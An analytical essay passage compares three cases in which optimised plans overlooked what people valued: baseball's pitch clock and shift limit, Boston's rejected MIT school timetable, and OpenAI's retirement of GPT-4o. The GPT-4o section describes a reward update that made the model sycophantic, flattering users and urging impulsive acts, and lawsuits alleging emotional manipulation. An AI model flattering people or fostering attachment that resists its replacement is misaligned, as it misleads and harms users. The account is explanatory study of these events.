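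Batting average rose by five points (a point is 0.001) in 2023 and fell back to its 2022 level the next year. KSL's report concludes that the shift limit had little effect. Kennedy-Shaffer looked for a smaller effect by comparing left-handed and right-handed batters. From 2022 to 2023, the share of balls in play that became hits with the bases empty rose by 12 points for left-handers and 3 points for right-handers. Anything that affected all batters equally, such as faster pitching, should have moved both groups by the same amount, so the 9-point difference can be attributed to the shift limit. The difference persisted in 2024.

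Left-handers' rate of reaching base also rose by 9 points more than right-handers' did. Their turns with nobody on base made up only 23.3% of all plate appearances, so the gain across the league was about 2 points, or one extra runner every 500 plate appearances (six or seven games). Right-handers also faced some shifts, so the comparison may understate the effect, but even twice the effect would be barely noticeable. The rule probably worked as intended but was much too weak to offset the rise in pitching speed.

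The league is still trying to raise batting averages. The Ringer's *MLB Has a Plan to Prop Up Batting Averages* (2026) describes an experiment that limits where outfielders may stand, and FanGraphs' *MLB To Implement Experimental Minor League Rule Changes for 2026* (2026) reports that the minor leagues are testing five sets of new rules.

Attendance is the hardest result to interpret. It rose by 9.6% in 2023, and Front Office Sports calls the rules a major factor. Shorter, livelier games may well have helped, but attendance was still recovering from the pandemic in 2022, and the league also credits a new schedule, larger playoffs and star players. Growth since then has been slight. The 2026 total was about 340,000 higher than in 2025, but the Tampa Bay Rays gained 628,255 by moving back to their own stadium from a much smaller one, according to Associated Press' *MLB attendance rises for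 4th straight year to 71.75 million*. Total attendance at the other 29 clubs therefore fell.

### A clock in a game without one

The major leagues had never timed play in this way, and some of the early opposition could have been a defence of that tradition. The players, however, objected to how the league had handled the decision. In a statement quoted by Houston Press, their union said that the league had been "unwilling to meaningfully address the areas of concern" they had raised. Their objection was reasonable, because their votes could not change the result.

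Most of the trouble with the clock itself looks like a temporary problem of adjustment. Pitchers and batters had to give up routines they had practised for years, and umpires penalised each lapse with a ball or a strike. Players broke the time limits 1,048 times in 2023, 602 times in 2024, 465 times in 2025 and 387 times in 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Shane Baz leads pitch clock violations for 2nd straight season*. Even the 2023 total was less than one violation every two games. Some players learned to use the clock to their advantage. José Caballero of the New York Yankees would wait to look at the pitcher until just before the 8-second mark, but the league later ruled that this was deception.

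If people had mainly valued untimed play for its history, their objection to the clock should have lasted after players learned the new routine. There is little sign that it did, though some older fans may have stopped coming even as total attendance held steady. The clock also partly restored tradition. Games in 2024 were the shortest since 1984, so people who grew up with baseball before then got back something close to the pace they remembered. The league likewise defended the shift limit as a way to restore traditional results when a batter hits the ball.

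### Does the clock injure pitchers?

The most serious remaining criticism is that pitchers now have too little time to recover between throws. *The Major League Baseball Pitch Clock* (2025) notes that the players' union has suggested this may raise the risk of injury. If so, the four reasons for resistance don't cover the objection, because a torn elbow ligament is a lasting harm that the league should have taken into account from the start.

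The critics' main evidence comes from Ashy and colleagues, who studied 537 pitchers. Their average time between pitches fell from 20.5 seconds in 2022 to 17.1 in 2023. Each second less was associated with 19% higher odds of injury in 2023, after adjusting for age and whether the pitcher started games.

This figure is hard to reconcile with the overall number of injuries. A fall of 3.4 seconds would multiply the odds of injury by 1.19 to the power of 3.4, or about 1.8. Of the 537 pitchers, 239 (45%) got hurt in 2023, so without the clock only about 31% would have. Such a large increase should be visible in league records, but other researchers have not found one. Pitchers who sped up most may have differed from the rest in some other way. However, the margin of error extends down to 5% a second, which would mean a much less noticeable rise, from about 40% to 45%.

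Other studies have mostly not linked the pitch clock to more injuries. Among the 200 pitchers who threw most each season, the injury rate fell from 50.4% in 2021 and 2022 to 39.3% in 2023 and 2024, according to *Pitch Counts and Injury Incidence in Major League Baseball* (2026). This comparison probably makes the clock look safer than it is. The 2021 season followed one that the pandemic had cut short, which may have left pitchers unprepared for a full workload. The sample also leaves out a pitcher who tears a ligament in April, because he throws too little that season to be among the busiest 200. This matters because *The Impact of the Pitch Clock on UCL Surgery Rates and Performance* (2025) found that elbow-ligament operations now tend to come earlier in the season, although it found no change in their number.

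Puga, Box and colleagues (2025), in *Major League Baseball Pitchers Experienced Increased Flexor Tendon and Forearm Injuries*, counted fewer injuries in 2024 than in 2021 (366, down from 467), but more injuries to the forearm and its tendons. *The pitch timer is not associated with increased upper extremity injuries* (2025) found no rise in arm injuries over the same four seasons, although pitchers with shoulder injuries missed more games than before. These results make a large general increase in injuries unlikely, but the clock could still have caused a small one, or made particular injuries more common or more severe.

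MLB (2024) interviewed more than 200 experts for its report on pitchers' injuries. Most blamed the pursuit of speed and maximum effort, and MLB found too little evidence to blame the pitch clock. The league had an interest in that conclusion because it had introduced the clock, but injuries had been rising for many years before 2023. MLB also attributes the decline in balls in play, which the 2023 rules were meant to reverse, to hard throwing.

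According to the report, pitchers are at least partly aware of the risk and accept it because throwing hard helps them win games and contracts. A pitcher who eased off to protect his elbow could lose his place to someone who didn't, just as a club that played for entertainment would lose to the others. The report therefore recommends considering rule changes that would give clubs and pitchers a reason to value health and longevity.

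## Boston's school timetable: an optimal plan that parents rejected

In December 2017, Boston's public school district published new start times for 105 of its 125 schools, chosen with software written by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The timetable would have let teenagers sleep later, sent more young children home before dark and saved about $12 million a year on buses. Parents reacted much faster than baseball, which took about 20 years to respond to what its clubs' formulas had left out. A petition against the timetable appeared the night it was published, and the district withdrew the plan two weeks later.

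### Why start times and bus routes depend on each other

A school bus in Boston carries pupils for one school at a time, but it can make several trips in a morning if the schools start at different times. Suppose three schools need ten buses each. If they all start at 8:30, the district needs 30 buses. If they start at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30, the same ten buses can serve all three if each bus can get from one school to the first stop of its next trip in time. The district therefore can't estimate what a timetable would cost without working out the bus routes, which themselves depend on the start times.

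According to *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019), Boston had used those three start times since 1990. Schools were supposed to rotate through them every five years, but the district never enforced the rule, and most schools kept their 1990 times. By 2017, 74% of high school students started before 8:00, although American paediatricians recommend 8:30 or later because teenagers' body clocks keep them awake at night. Buses took up more than a tenth of the district's $1 billion budget. Staff planned the routes by hand, so they had no practical way to find out what a different timetable would cost.

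### From bus stops to a timetable

The district held a public competition for a better method, which the MIT team won. Their program plans the routes in five steps:

1. It assigns each pupil to a stop within walking distance, using as few stops as possible.
2. It links each school's stops into trips that fit the size of the bus and keep every ride below a maximum length.
3. It repeats the second step to produce several sets of trips for each school, some with fewer buses and others with shorter rides.
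4. It picks one set for each school so that the city as a whole can reuse as many buses as possible.
5. It gives each bus its list of trips for the day.

Most of the improvement comes from the fourth step. In tests on invented districts, choosing between just two sets of trips for each school improved the result by 20%, because the best routes for one school can make its buses late for the next.

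Planning the routes for every possible timetable would take far too long, so the researchers used a proxy for the cost of transport. Take two trips with a gap of δ minutes between the end of the first and the start of the second, and let T be the longest gap worth using. If one bus can make both trips and δ is less than T, the pair has a cost of

δ/T − 1

and otherwise its cost is 0. A perfect connection therefore costs −1, and a gap of half the maximum costs −0.5. Adding up these costs for every pair of trips shows how well the start times of two schools fit together. The researchers added a term that spreads start times across the morning, because the program otherwise put too few schools at either end.

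The full objective is a weighted sum,

w₁·C₁ + w₂·C₂ + w₃·C₃ + …

in which each C is the cost of a timetable on one of the district's aims, including transport, and each w is a weight that the district chooses. The program picks a few schools at random, finds the best times for them while the other schools stay put, and repeats this until it finds no further improvement. This usually gives a very good timetable but does not guarantee the best one.

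### What the district asked for

After a public consultation that began in 2016, the district settled on four aims. As many high school students as possible should start after 8:00 a.m., and as few elementary pupils as possible should finish after 4:00 p.m. Schools with many special-education pupils should have priority, and any money saved on buses should go to classrooms. The district wanted to meet these aims fairly across the city. In December 2017 its governing board, the School Committee, voted unanimously that every future timetable should optimise these criteria.

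Disruption to families was not one of the four. The researchers knew how to include it, by giving each school a penalty for any start time other than its present one. Their technical appendix lists "limiting change from the current bell times" among the objectives they explored with the district. Bertsimas and colleagues do not publish the weights behind the plan that Boston chose, so disruption may have had a small weight or none. A large weight seems unlikely, because the plan changed the bell times of 85% of schools, with a median change of one hour, according to *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*.

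The effect of such a penalty depends on how it grows with the size of the change, as well as on its weight. If it is proportional to the change, moving one school by two hours incurs the same penalty as moving four schools by half an hour each. If it is proportional to the square of the change, the penalty for the two-hour move is four times the total for the four smaller ones. The district could also have limited how far any school's start time moved, for example to one hour.

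Parents' preferences were not on the list either, although the district had collected them. In a survey, parents and staff rated each start time between 7:00 and 9:30 on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers rescaled the answers so that each person's favourite time counted as 1 and least favourite as 0, then averaged them. This corrected for some people rating everything higher than others did. But it also gave a parent who would lose her job over a 7:15 start no more weight than one who would only find it inconvenient.

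The program showed that each extra point of average satisfaction could require dozens more buses and cost tens of millions of dollars. Parents also disagreed widely, even within a single school. In Boston Public Schools' *Adjusting School Start Times* (2017), a presentation to the School Committee, one parent concludes that the district should take parental preference "largely off the table" and concentrate on pupils' biological needs and efficiency. The district did roughly this. However, parents who prefer different start times may still dislike the same one. A parent who prefers 8:00 and another who prefers 9:00 may both object to 7:15, especially if their school has started at 9:30 for decades. The survey asked how people felt about each start time, not how they would feel about moving to it.

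### What the plan would have achieved

The plan did very well on the district's own aims. It would have cut the share of high school students starting before 8:00 from 74% to 6%, and the share of elementary pupils finishing after 4:00 from 33% to 15%. Besides the estimate of $12 million a year, Bertsimas and colleagues mention up to $18 million for classrooms.

The old timetable was also unequal. Elementary schools started later in wealthier neighbourhoods, and 30% of black students started before 8:00, compared with 10% of white students, according to Route Fifty's *How One City Saved $5 Million by Routing School Buses*. In the district's own comparison, which the law professor Ellen Goodman gives in The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process*, white students were the only group more likely to start between 8:00 and 9:00 than at any other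 time, though only 39% of them did. Under the plan, about 54% of students in each major racial group would have started in that popular hour.

### What families found in December 2017

The district published the new times about nine months before they were due to take effect. Seventeen schools, most for younger children, would open at least two hours earlier, and five would open at least two hours later (Dorchester Reporter's *Parents are pushing back on rescheduled school start times*). Some families would have to move from a 9:30 start to 7:15. Parents with children of different ages could face three different bus schedules.

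At the Mendell Elementary School in Roxbury, lessons would have ended at 1:55 instead of 4:10, and some other schools would have finished at 1:30. Patrick Banfield, who had a five-year-old son at Mendell and whose wife also worked, expected parents to pay thousands of dollars more for after-school care. The plan treated Mendell's new time as an improvement because pupils would no longer finish after 4:00, and the measure did not distinguish between 3:55 and 1:55. Pan and colleagues would call this an ontological error, because the district had the right goal, getting small children home at a sensible hour, but measured it poorly.

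The Henderson School in Dorchester, which teaches children with serious medical needs alongside other pupils from kindergarten to the end of high school, would have opened at 7:15 instead of 8:30. One pupil, three-year-old Lucy Karp, used a feeding tube and a walker and travelled with a nurse, and her family needed almost two hours to get her ready. The district had promised to make exceptions for schools like this one, and special education was one of its four aims. But without a constraint to protect Henderson, gains at other schools could outweigh its loss.

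*5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* (2017) reports that the petition drew nearly 9,000 signatures and that 200 opponents attended a School Committee meeting. Some carried signs reading "Families over algorithms". The superintendent, Tommy Chang, told the meeting the goal had been "to make the most equitable decisions for the entire school system" (WBUR, 2017). Five city councillors asked for a delay, and on 22 December the district gave way.

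Some families welcomed the plan. Many high school students celebrated online, and Maggie Mancuso, who had three children at Henderson, looked forward to having them home earlier. She thought other parents were panicking and would find that things worked out. For some that was probably true, since rearranging shifts and childcare is a temporary difficulty. But a family new to Mendell, with no old routine to rearrange, would still have had a five-year-old finishing school at 1:55 while both parents were at work. Tradition also doesn't explain much of the opposition, because parents talked about sleep, work and childcare rather than the history of their school's start time.

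### Why 17 meetings did not reveal the opposition

Boston Public Schools told the School Committee in November 2017 that it had engaged about 20,000 people. That total appears to include more than 10,000 website views. The district's 17 community events reached just over 300 members of the public, or two to three per school. The survey reached many more, with answers from 6,365 parents and 2,102 staff.

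A larger turnout might not have helped, because the district was asking about principles. People at the meetings agreed that teenagers should start later, that young children should not finish after 4:00, that savings should go to classrooms and that no school should get special treatment. These principles are hard to object to, but if high schools gave up the early start, other schools would have to take it because of the buses, and nobody at the meetings could tell which ones. Citizens for Public Schools (2018), a campaign group, complained that in 18 months of consultation the district had never shown parents the changes it was considering. Many of the parents who protested said they supported later high schools but did not see why their own school's start time had to change so much.

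The district did have one hint that people valued stability. Its presentation quotes a teacher at a late-starting school who wrote "please don't change us!", though officials used the comment to show that some people like late starts.

If the district had published a draft timetable before the vote, parents could have responded to their children's new school times. In 2018 the Boston Globe published a simulation that let readers vary the importance of cost, parents' preferences and students' health and see how the timetable changed. Joi Ito, an MIT professor who wrote *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, thinks such a tool would have been extremely useful from the start.

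### Who protested, and why

One explanation is that families valued stability, which the objective left out. Goodman suggests that the researchers could have run the program again with more weight on stability, particularly for families with children at different schools. Ito says they could have added constraints to rule out extreme cases such as the 1:30 finish. Goodman warns that more stability would have meant less equity, since a timetable that changes little preserves most of the existing inequality. She gives no figures, so it is unclear how much the district would have had to give up to avoid only the worst changes.

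Another explanation is that a better-off minority was defending its advantage. On the day the plan collapsed, Ito co-signed a newspaper article criticising the district's process. A month later, the MIT researchers showed him a photograph of the protesters, and he began to doubt his position. Nearly all of the protesters were white, although white families made up about 15% of the school population. The researchers also noticed that most critics at the meeting came from wealthier parts of the city, where elementary schools tended to start later and so had more to lose.

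But a photograph shows only who came to a meeting. According to Goodman, two civil rights groups, the NAACP and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights, also opposed the plan, because they thought poorer families were less able to rearrange their days. The district lacked good evidence to contradict them, because fewer people had answered the survey at schools with more disadvantaged pupils, and Bertsimas and colleagues say it was unclear whether poorer and richer families wanted different times for their younger children. The plan would have given every racial group an equal share of the popular times, but that does not show that every group could cope equally well with the change. A parent who can't change her shifts may be worse off even if her child gets a start time that most people like.

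Wealthy parents also need someone to look after a five-year-old at two in the afternoon, so the protesters' wealth doesn't make their complaints false. But a district should consider who is complaining when it interprets the number of complaints. Ito suspects that families who were happy with the new times paid less attention. Few people had campaigned for the students who would have gained from the plan, and those students kept their early starts when the district withdrew it.

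The remaining explanation is that the process failed. Lucy's father, Roy Karp, called the timetable a "fait accompli" and said the district was only doing damage control. On its website, the district suggested after-school programmes, letters to employers and transfers to other schools, but offered no way to request a new calculation. In *Let's Have a Conversation*, Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026) attribute the plan's failure to people feeling excluded. Their view carries some weight because Martin helped build Boston's model.

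If process had been the main complaint, parents should have been willing to accept the same timetable after a fairer consultation. Ito believes most people would have agreed the timetable was better on the whole if they had understood its aims. But many protesters already accepted the main aim and still rejected their own school's new time. Goodman allows that too many families may have found the changes unacceptable however well the district explained them. The petition also began when families saw their new times, and more than a year of consultation before that had not prepared the researchers for the backlash.

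Most of the anger therefore arose because the plan's objective left out disruption, and the consultation explains why the district discovered that anger so late. Privilege probably made some objections louder than others, but it can't explain why civil rights groups objected.

### The bus routes that Boston kept

The district had already adopted the MIT team's bus routes in the summer of 2017, and they caused no similar revolt. The team's program could serve every school with 530 buses, while the hand-drawn routes needed 650. To ease the transition, the district removed only 50 buses in the first year, a cut of about 7%, and saved about $5 million. The average ride stayed at around 23 minutes, and staff continued to adjust the routes by hand. The district was still using the program in its third year, but the old start times remained in place.

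Routes change every year as children move up a grade or change schools (The 74), so families had less of a settled routine to lose. The district also gave up more than half of the possible reduction in buses to make the change easier, whereas the new timetable would have changed most schools' hours at once. An algorithm had also redrawn the routes, so the use of an algorithm can't have been the main objection to the timetable, though Ito thinks it upset some parents.

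The researchers later lowered their expectations of what a district would accept. In *Policy Analytics in Public School Operations*, Bertsimas and Delarue leave family preferences out of their model and think it unlikely that a district where families choose their schools would fully adopt a purely optimised plan. They recommend using such plans as a baseline for comparing policies. Boston used a simplified version this way to choose between scenarios for its 2021 summer programme.

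### San Francisco lets officials choose

In December 2020 the San Francisco Unified School District (SFUSD) asked Arthur Delarue, one of the Boston researchers, for help. A California law required that, by autumn 2022, high schools start no earlier than 8:30 and middle schools no earlier than 8:00. The district's schools had as many as 18 different start times. Delarue worked with Zhen Lian and Sébastien Martin on the project, which they describe in *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*.

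In an earlier abstract of the study, Lian describes a chicken-and-egg problem in which officials know what they want from a timetable but can't calculate one, and the researchers who can don't know enough about what officials want. Progress is slow if each side has to wait for the other after every change, and reducing this dependence helps more than speeding up either side's work.

The researchers therefore gave officials a tool to use on their own. They replaced Boston's detailed estimate of transport costs with a simpler one, which cut the time to produce a timetable from 30 minutes to tens of seconds. The resulting timetables were good enough to keep bus costs under control, though not necessarily the cheapest. Officials worked in a Google spreadsheet, where they could tick boxes to add constraints and see new options (UVA Darden). They could also see how each choice affected costs, community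 preferences and existing routines, according to INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025).

By April 2021 San Francisco's school district had chosen three start times, 7:50, 8:40 and 9:30. It also matched the finishing times of many neighbouring elementary schools so that teachers could train together. The changes covered all 133 schools and saved more than $5 million a year. Three schools that combine elementary and middle grades got an extra year before moving to 9:30 (SFUSD, 2022).

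San Francisco had an easier task than Boston, so the interactive tool may not fully explain the calmer reception. State law already required later starts for teenagers. Schools had been teaching online because of the pandemic, so many families would have had to change their morning routines whatever the timetable. The district announced the new times on 25 May for a return on 16 August (SFUSD, 2021). Families had less than three months' notice, compared with nine in Boston, so short notice alone can't explain Boston's revolt. It is unclear how much parents took part in San Francisco. Drossman and colleagues include them among the people who used the tools, but the study's abstract mentions only policymakers.

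Researchers surveyed about 27,000 elementary school parents and staff in 2022, and a majority approved of the changes. *Surprise?* (2023), a student poster by Shrey Patel, gives more detail from 6,304 responses, mostly from parents. Average satisfaction was 3.26 on a scale from 1 to 5, slightly better than neutral, and it depended heavily on which start time people got:

| Start time received | Average satisfaction |
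|---|---|
| First choice | 4.09 |
| Second choice | 2.73 |
| Third choice | 1.84 |

If these averages cover the same people as the overall figure, between 39% and 63% of those people got their first choice. The approval may therefore mainly show that many families got the time they wanted. Asian respondents averaged 3.41 and African American respondents 2.98, just below neutral. Response rates ranged from under 10% to almost 50% across schools, so the 27,000 may be the number of people the district asked rather than the number who answered. Families had also lived with the new times for most of a school year before the survey, and some of those who disliked them most may have adapted or left by then.

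In their more recent work on San Francisco, Drossman and colleagues make disruption one of the two main objectives, alongside transport costs. They tested whether a chatbot connected to an optimisation program could help people find the timetable they wanted, using a simplified problem with ten schools, three start times and 59,049 possible timetables. AI programs played the parents, principals and officials. When these simulated stakeholders could discuss proposed timetables with the chatbot, they reached their best timetable 65% of the time, compared with 17% after a single exchange, even though they tried to state all their wishes at the start. This suggests that a one-off survey like Boston's can miss a lot. But the simulated stakeholders had fixed preferences, whereas a real parent may not know how much a 7:15 start matters until she sees it next to the name of her child's school.

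## Retiring GPT-4o: better benchmark scores and users who wanted the old model

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the AI model that most customers of its chatbot ChatGPT had been using, with GPT-5. The new model was much more capable. It scores 150.0 on an index that the research institute Epoch AI compiles from many capability tests, compared with 128.8 for GPT-4o. Users began protesting within hours, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. It permanently retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026.

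Many of the protesters cared less about what a model could do than about how it talked to them. Warmth therefore looks like an omitted preference, like the market-square stop in the bus example. But OpenAI had shaped GPT-4o partly by what users approved of, whereas nobody had adjusted the market-day bus to make the pensioners fond of it. In April 2025, OpenAI had withdrawn an update because the model had started to flatter people.

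### Removed, restored and retired

Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, calculates that GPT-4o was ChatGPT's standard model for 451 days before GPT-5 replaced it. At the launch event, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Users filled an online question session with complaints, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon agreed to let subscribers keep choosing the old model. He said the company would monitor their usage before deciding how long to keep it, according to ITHome's *下架 8 个月，GPT-4o 的拯救行动居然还在继续*, a Chinese report on the campaign to save GPT-4o.

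On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move tasks such as brainstorming to other models, and because they preferred its "conversational style and warmth". It said it had since given newer models more personality and let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic the models sounded. It also said that retiring old models would let it concentrate on the ones most people used.

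OpenAI also said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That could be 500,000 people, based on the 500 million weekly users ChatGPT had in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The percentage may also count users who could not choose GPT-4o. A February 2026 petition, which ITHome describes, objected that free users could not select the model and that paying users had to switch back to it by hand. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose. Even so, most people who could have kept GPT-4o were not using it six months after the protest. Many had probably got used to the newer models, or had never minded the change.

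A share of users also can't show how much each of them would lose. Boston's survey of parents had the same weakness.

Some business customers could use GPT-4o in their customised chatbots until 3 April (OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*). Programmers could still use it through OpenAI's API, which lets other companies build a model into their software. OpenAI is due to remove the remaining versions of GPT-4o from the API on 14 January 2027, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026).

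### A tool, a companion or a choice

The protesters posted on the social network X under the hashtag #keep4o. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English posts from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers read and sorted all of them by complaint. About 13% of the posts described depending on GPT-4o for work or other tasks, and about 27% expressed attachment to it as a companion. Those figures include the 6% that did both. More than half the posts fitted none of the study's ten categories.

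Some users saw GPT-4o as a tool and had spent months learning how to get good results from it. One, who used it as a creative partner, called its sudden removal "a huge blow to business". Others had named their chatbot and did not think a different model could be the same character, including one who wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

Users also complained that OpenAI had taken away their choice of model. Lai used one set of keywords to find posts that mentioned this and another to find posts that argued about rights, consent or fair treatment. Of the posts that mentioned losing the choice, 27.7% also made such an argument, compared with 14.9% of the rest. Lai found no clear link between mentioning the lost choice and expressing grief or betrayal.

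The link with rights came mainly from 31 posts that used strong words such as "forced", and 16 of those posts argued about rights. Someone who writes that a company forced a change on them is already close to complaining about rights, so the link does not show that removing the choice caused the protest. The sample also came from only 381 accounts.

Wu's much larger study covers 61,846 original posts by 6,270 accounts in 38 languages, from August 2025 to March 2026. About 40% of the posts that were clear enough to classify gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes. A post could have up to two reasons.

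| Reason given | Share of posts with a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support and a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| Style and quality of its answers | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.3% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28.2% |
| Wider social or ethical values | 25.2% |
| Personalised help and a shared history of working together | 11.4% |

Companionship is the most common reason in both studies, but it does not dominate in Wu's. The row for personalised help probably undercounts the people who had lost a useful tool, because the rows about answer quality and replacements would include some of them too.

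The demands in the posts are just as mixed. In 42% of the posts that made a specific demand, users wanted continued access to GPT-4o, and in 46% they wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility. In about 12% they asked for a fairer transition, such as longer notice or an adequate replacement, and in only 1% for compensation or another remedy for their losses. If the main problem had been the trouble of switching, we would expect more people to have asked for help with it. But people whose only problem was switching had little reason to keep posting for eight months, so the sample over-represents those with a lasting grievance.

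Everyone in these samples used the campaign's hashtag, so the percentages describe campaigners rather than ChatGPT's users in general. Wu classified the posts with GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the disputed model. So far, one human researcher has checked the classification of reasons on 200 posts. Agreement with the majority classification of five AI models ranged from moderate to good for the six reasons in the table. Wu has not yet tested the classification of demands in the same way.

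### Was the new model really colder?

A familiar model can seem warmer simply because people are used to it. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested the complaint by sending the same scripted messages to three OpenAI models. They used 14 scenarios, including grief, panic attacks, suicidal thoughts and a teenager looking for an AI friend. They ran each ten-message conversation five times on each model, and an automated system scored the 2,100 answers from 1 to 10.

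GPT-4o averaged 8.73 for empathy and GPT-5-mini, a small version of its successor, averaged 8.83, a difference that could easily be chance. The models differed more clearly on safety. GPT-5-mini was better at recognising a crisis, scoring 9.20 to GPT-4o's 8.41. In a conversation with a child who self-harmed, GPT-4o scored only 3.6 for the early messages, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. But GPT-5-mini scored lower for the safety of its advice, 9.28 to GPT-4o's 9.70, because it was more willing to advise on matters that the scoring rules left to professionals.

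These results do not show that users imagined the difference. The scoring system came from the researchers' own company and rated whether an answer recognised and validated feelings, which a model can do in a tone that people dislike. The test did not measure humour, playfulness or memory of earlier conversations. The researchers also used the API, and Wu notes that OpenAI never released a fixed copy of the later GPT-4o that people had used in ChatGPT. OpenAI accepted that some subscribers preferred GPT-4o's warmth and changed later models in response, so it evidently did not think they had imagined the difference.

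The study's findings about crises are more useful, because campaigners who enjoy talking to a model may never find out how it answers a child in danger.

### The flattery update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

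OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During training, the model writes answers, several *reward signals* rate them, and highly rated kinds of answer become more likely. The signals include ratings of correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

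An invented example shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose the reward for an answer is

R = (1 − w)·P + w·U

where P is the main signal's score, U is the score for user approval, and w is the weight given to approval. An honest answer gets P = 8 and U = 5, while a flattering one gets P = 6 and U = 9.

| Weight of approval, w | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
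| 0.2 | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 0.3 | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| 0.4 | 6.8 | 7.2 |

Suppose w starts at 0.2 and two separate changes each add 0.1. The honest answer still scores higher after either change alone, but the flattering answer scores higher after both, and training then pushes the model towards flattery.

OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before release. The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard test questions. The company also ran an *A/B test*, in which a small group of users tries the new version and the company compares their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried the update seemed to like it. But the update had been trained partly to earn thumbs-up ratings, which are among the measures used in these tests, so the A/B test was a poor check on whether approval had become a misleading proxy.

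Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt "slightly off". They had no figures to support this, and some were more worried about its tone than about sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company had to choose between the testers' impressions and the users' apparent approval, and it released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

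The training fault was misweighting, in Pan and colleagues' terms, because the reward gave approval too much influence. Testing omitted sycophancy, so no score would have fallen as the model became more sycophantic. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's published guidelines for model behaviour already had a whole section against sycophancy.

In its first statement, quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The company promised to add sycophancy tests, let volunteers try some updates early, and block a release on testers' judgement even when the A/B results looked good. The last promise is hard to keep because such a rule could also delay good updates. It is hard to know how many, since OpenAI does not say how often testers had felt uneasy about an update that turned out to be fine.

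### When approval has shaped the product

User approval still influenced GPT-4o after OpenAI withdrew the update, because the company had already been updating the model's personality and using approval ratings to decide which versions to release. *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), a report in The Decoder, calls the model's style complacent and people-pleasing. Some users may therefore have become attached to GPT-4o because OpenAI had selected for answers that people liked, whether or not those answers were good for them. Others may have grown fond of the model they were used to.

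A preference can still deserve respect when someone else helped to create it. People grow fond of restaurants and radio presenters that work hard to please them, and we don't usually consider that fondness worthless. GPT-4o's users said it gave them a creative partner, a calming presence at night and, in one post that Lai quotes, relief from anxiety and depression. ITHome reports that some autistic users relied on it to sort out their feelings and put them into words. In an earlier study that Wu summarises, 18 users of Replika, a companion chatbot, said the relationship could be rewarding and improve their wellbeing. On this view, adults can judge what helps them, and a capability index doesn't measure what they lost when GPT-4o was retired.

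However, people would probably report the same benefits if the model were merely flattering them. Families began suing OpenAI in August 2025, and seven further lawsuits in November alleged that GPT-4o had manipulated users' emotions during long conversations. These are allegations, and a few terrible cases can't show how the model affected most people. But they involve a kind of harm that approval ratings wouldn't measure, since a person can like every answer in a conversation that leaves them worse off. Keeman and Keeman cite a researcher who regards the attachment itself as a safety concern, because a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its replacement.

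If every protest counts as a symptom of unhealthy attachment, OpenAI could dismiss any complaint, including reasonable ones. This argument also doesn't apply to someone who wanted GPT-4o for editing fiction. It needs separate evidence of harm, such as whether heavy users withdrew from friends or slept badly, and whether they recovered after losing the model. Lai and Wu analysed public posts, which aren't enough to establish any of this.

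Removing the model overnight was a bad way to end people's attachment to it, whether that attachment was valuable or harmful. People who benefited from the relationship had no chance to prepare, and a sudden loss could be especially hard on those who had become dependent. When an update abruptly changed Replika in 2023, users described grief and betrayal. OpenAI gave 15 days' notice in 2026, which was better than in August 2025 but still short for someone who had been attached to the model for more than a year. Lai suggests archives, optional access to old models and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new model.

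The two views differ on what should happen after the notice period. If the attachment is a real interest, there is a case for keeping the model available indefinitely, but if the attachment is harmful, indefinite access prolongs the harm.

In September 2025, OpenAI tried a compromise in which ChatGPT could switch to another model when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional subjects, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. Keeman and Keeman's results give some support for doing this in crises. But many of these users wanted GPT-4o for emotional conversation, so the switch could remove it when they valued it most. OpenAI had announced the system on 2 September, but it became a major grievance after the head of ChatGPT publicly confirmed the switching on 27 September. In Wu's sample, 21% of posts with a specific demand opposed this kind of interference with the model's behaviour. A clear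 notice at each switch would have answered the complaint about secrecy, but users would still have been moved off the model they had chosen.

### What developers now promise

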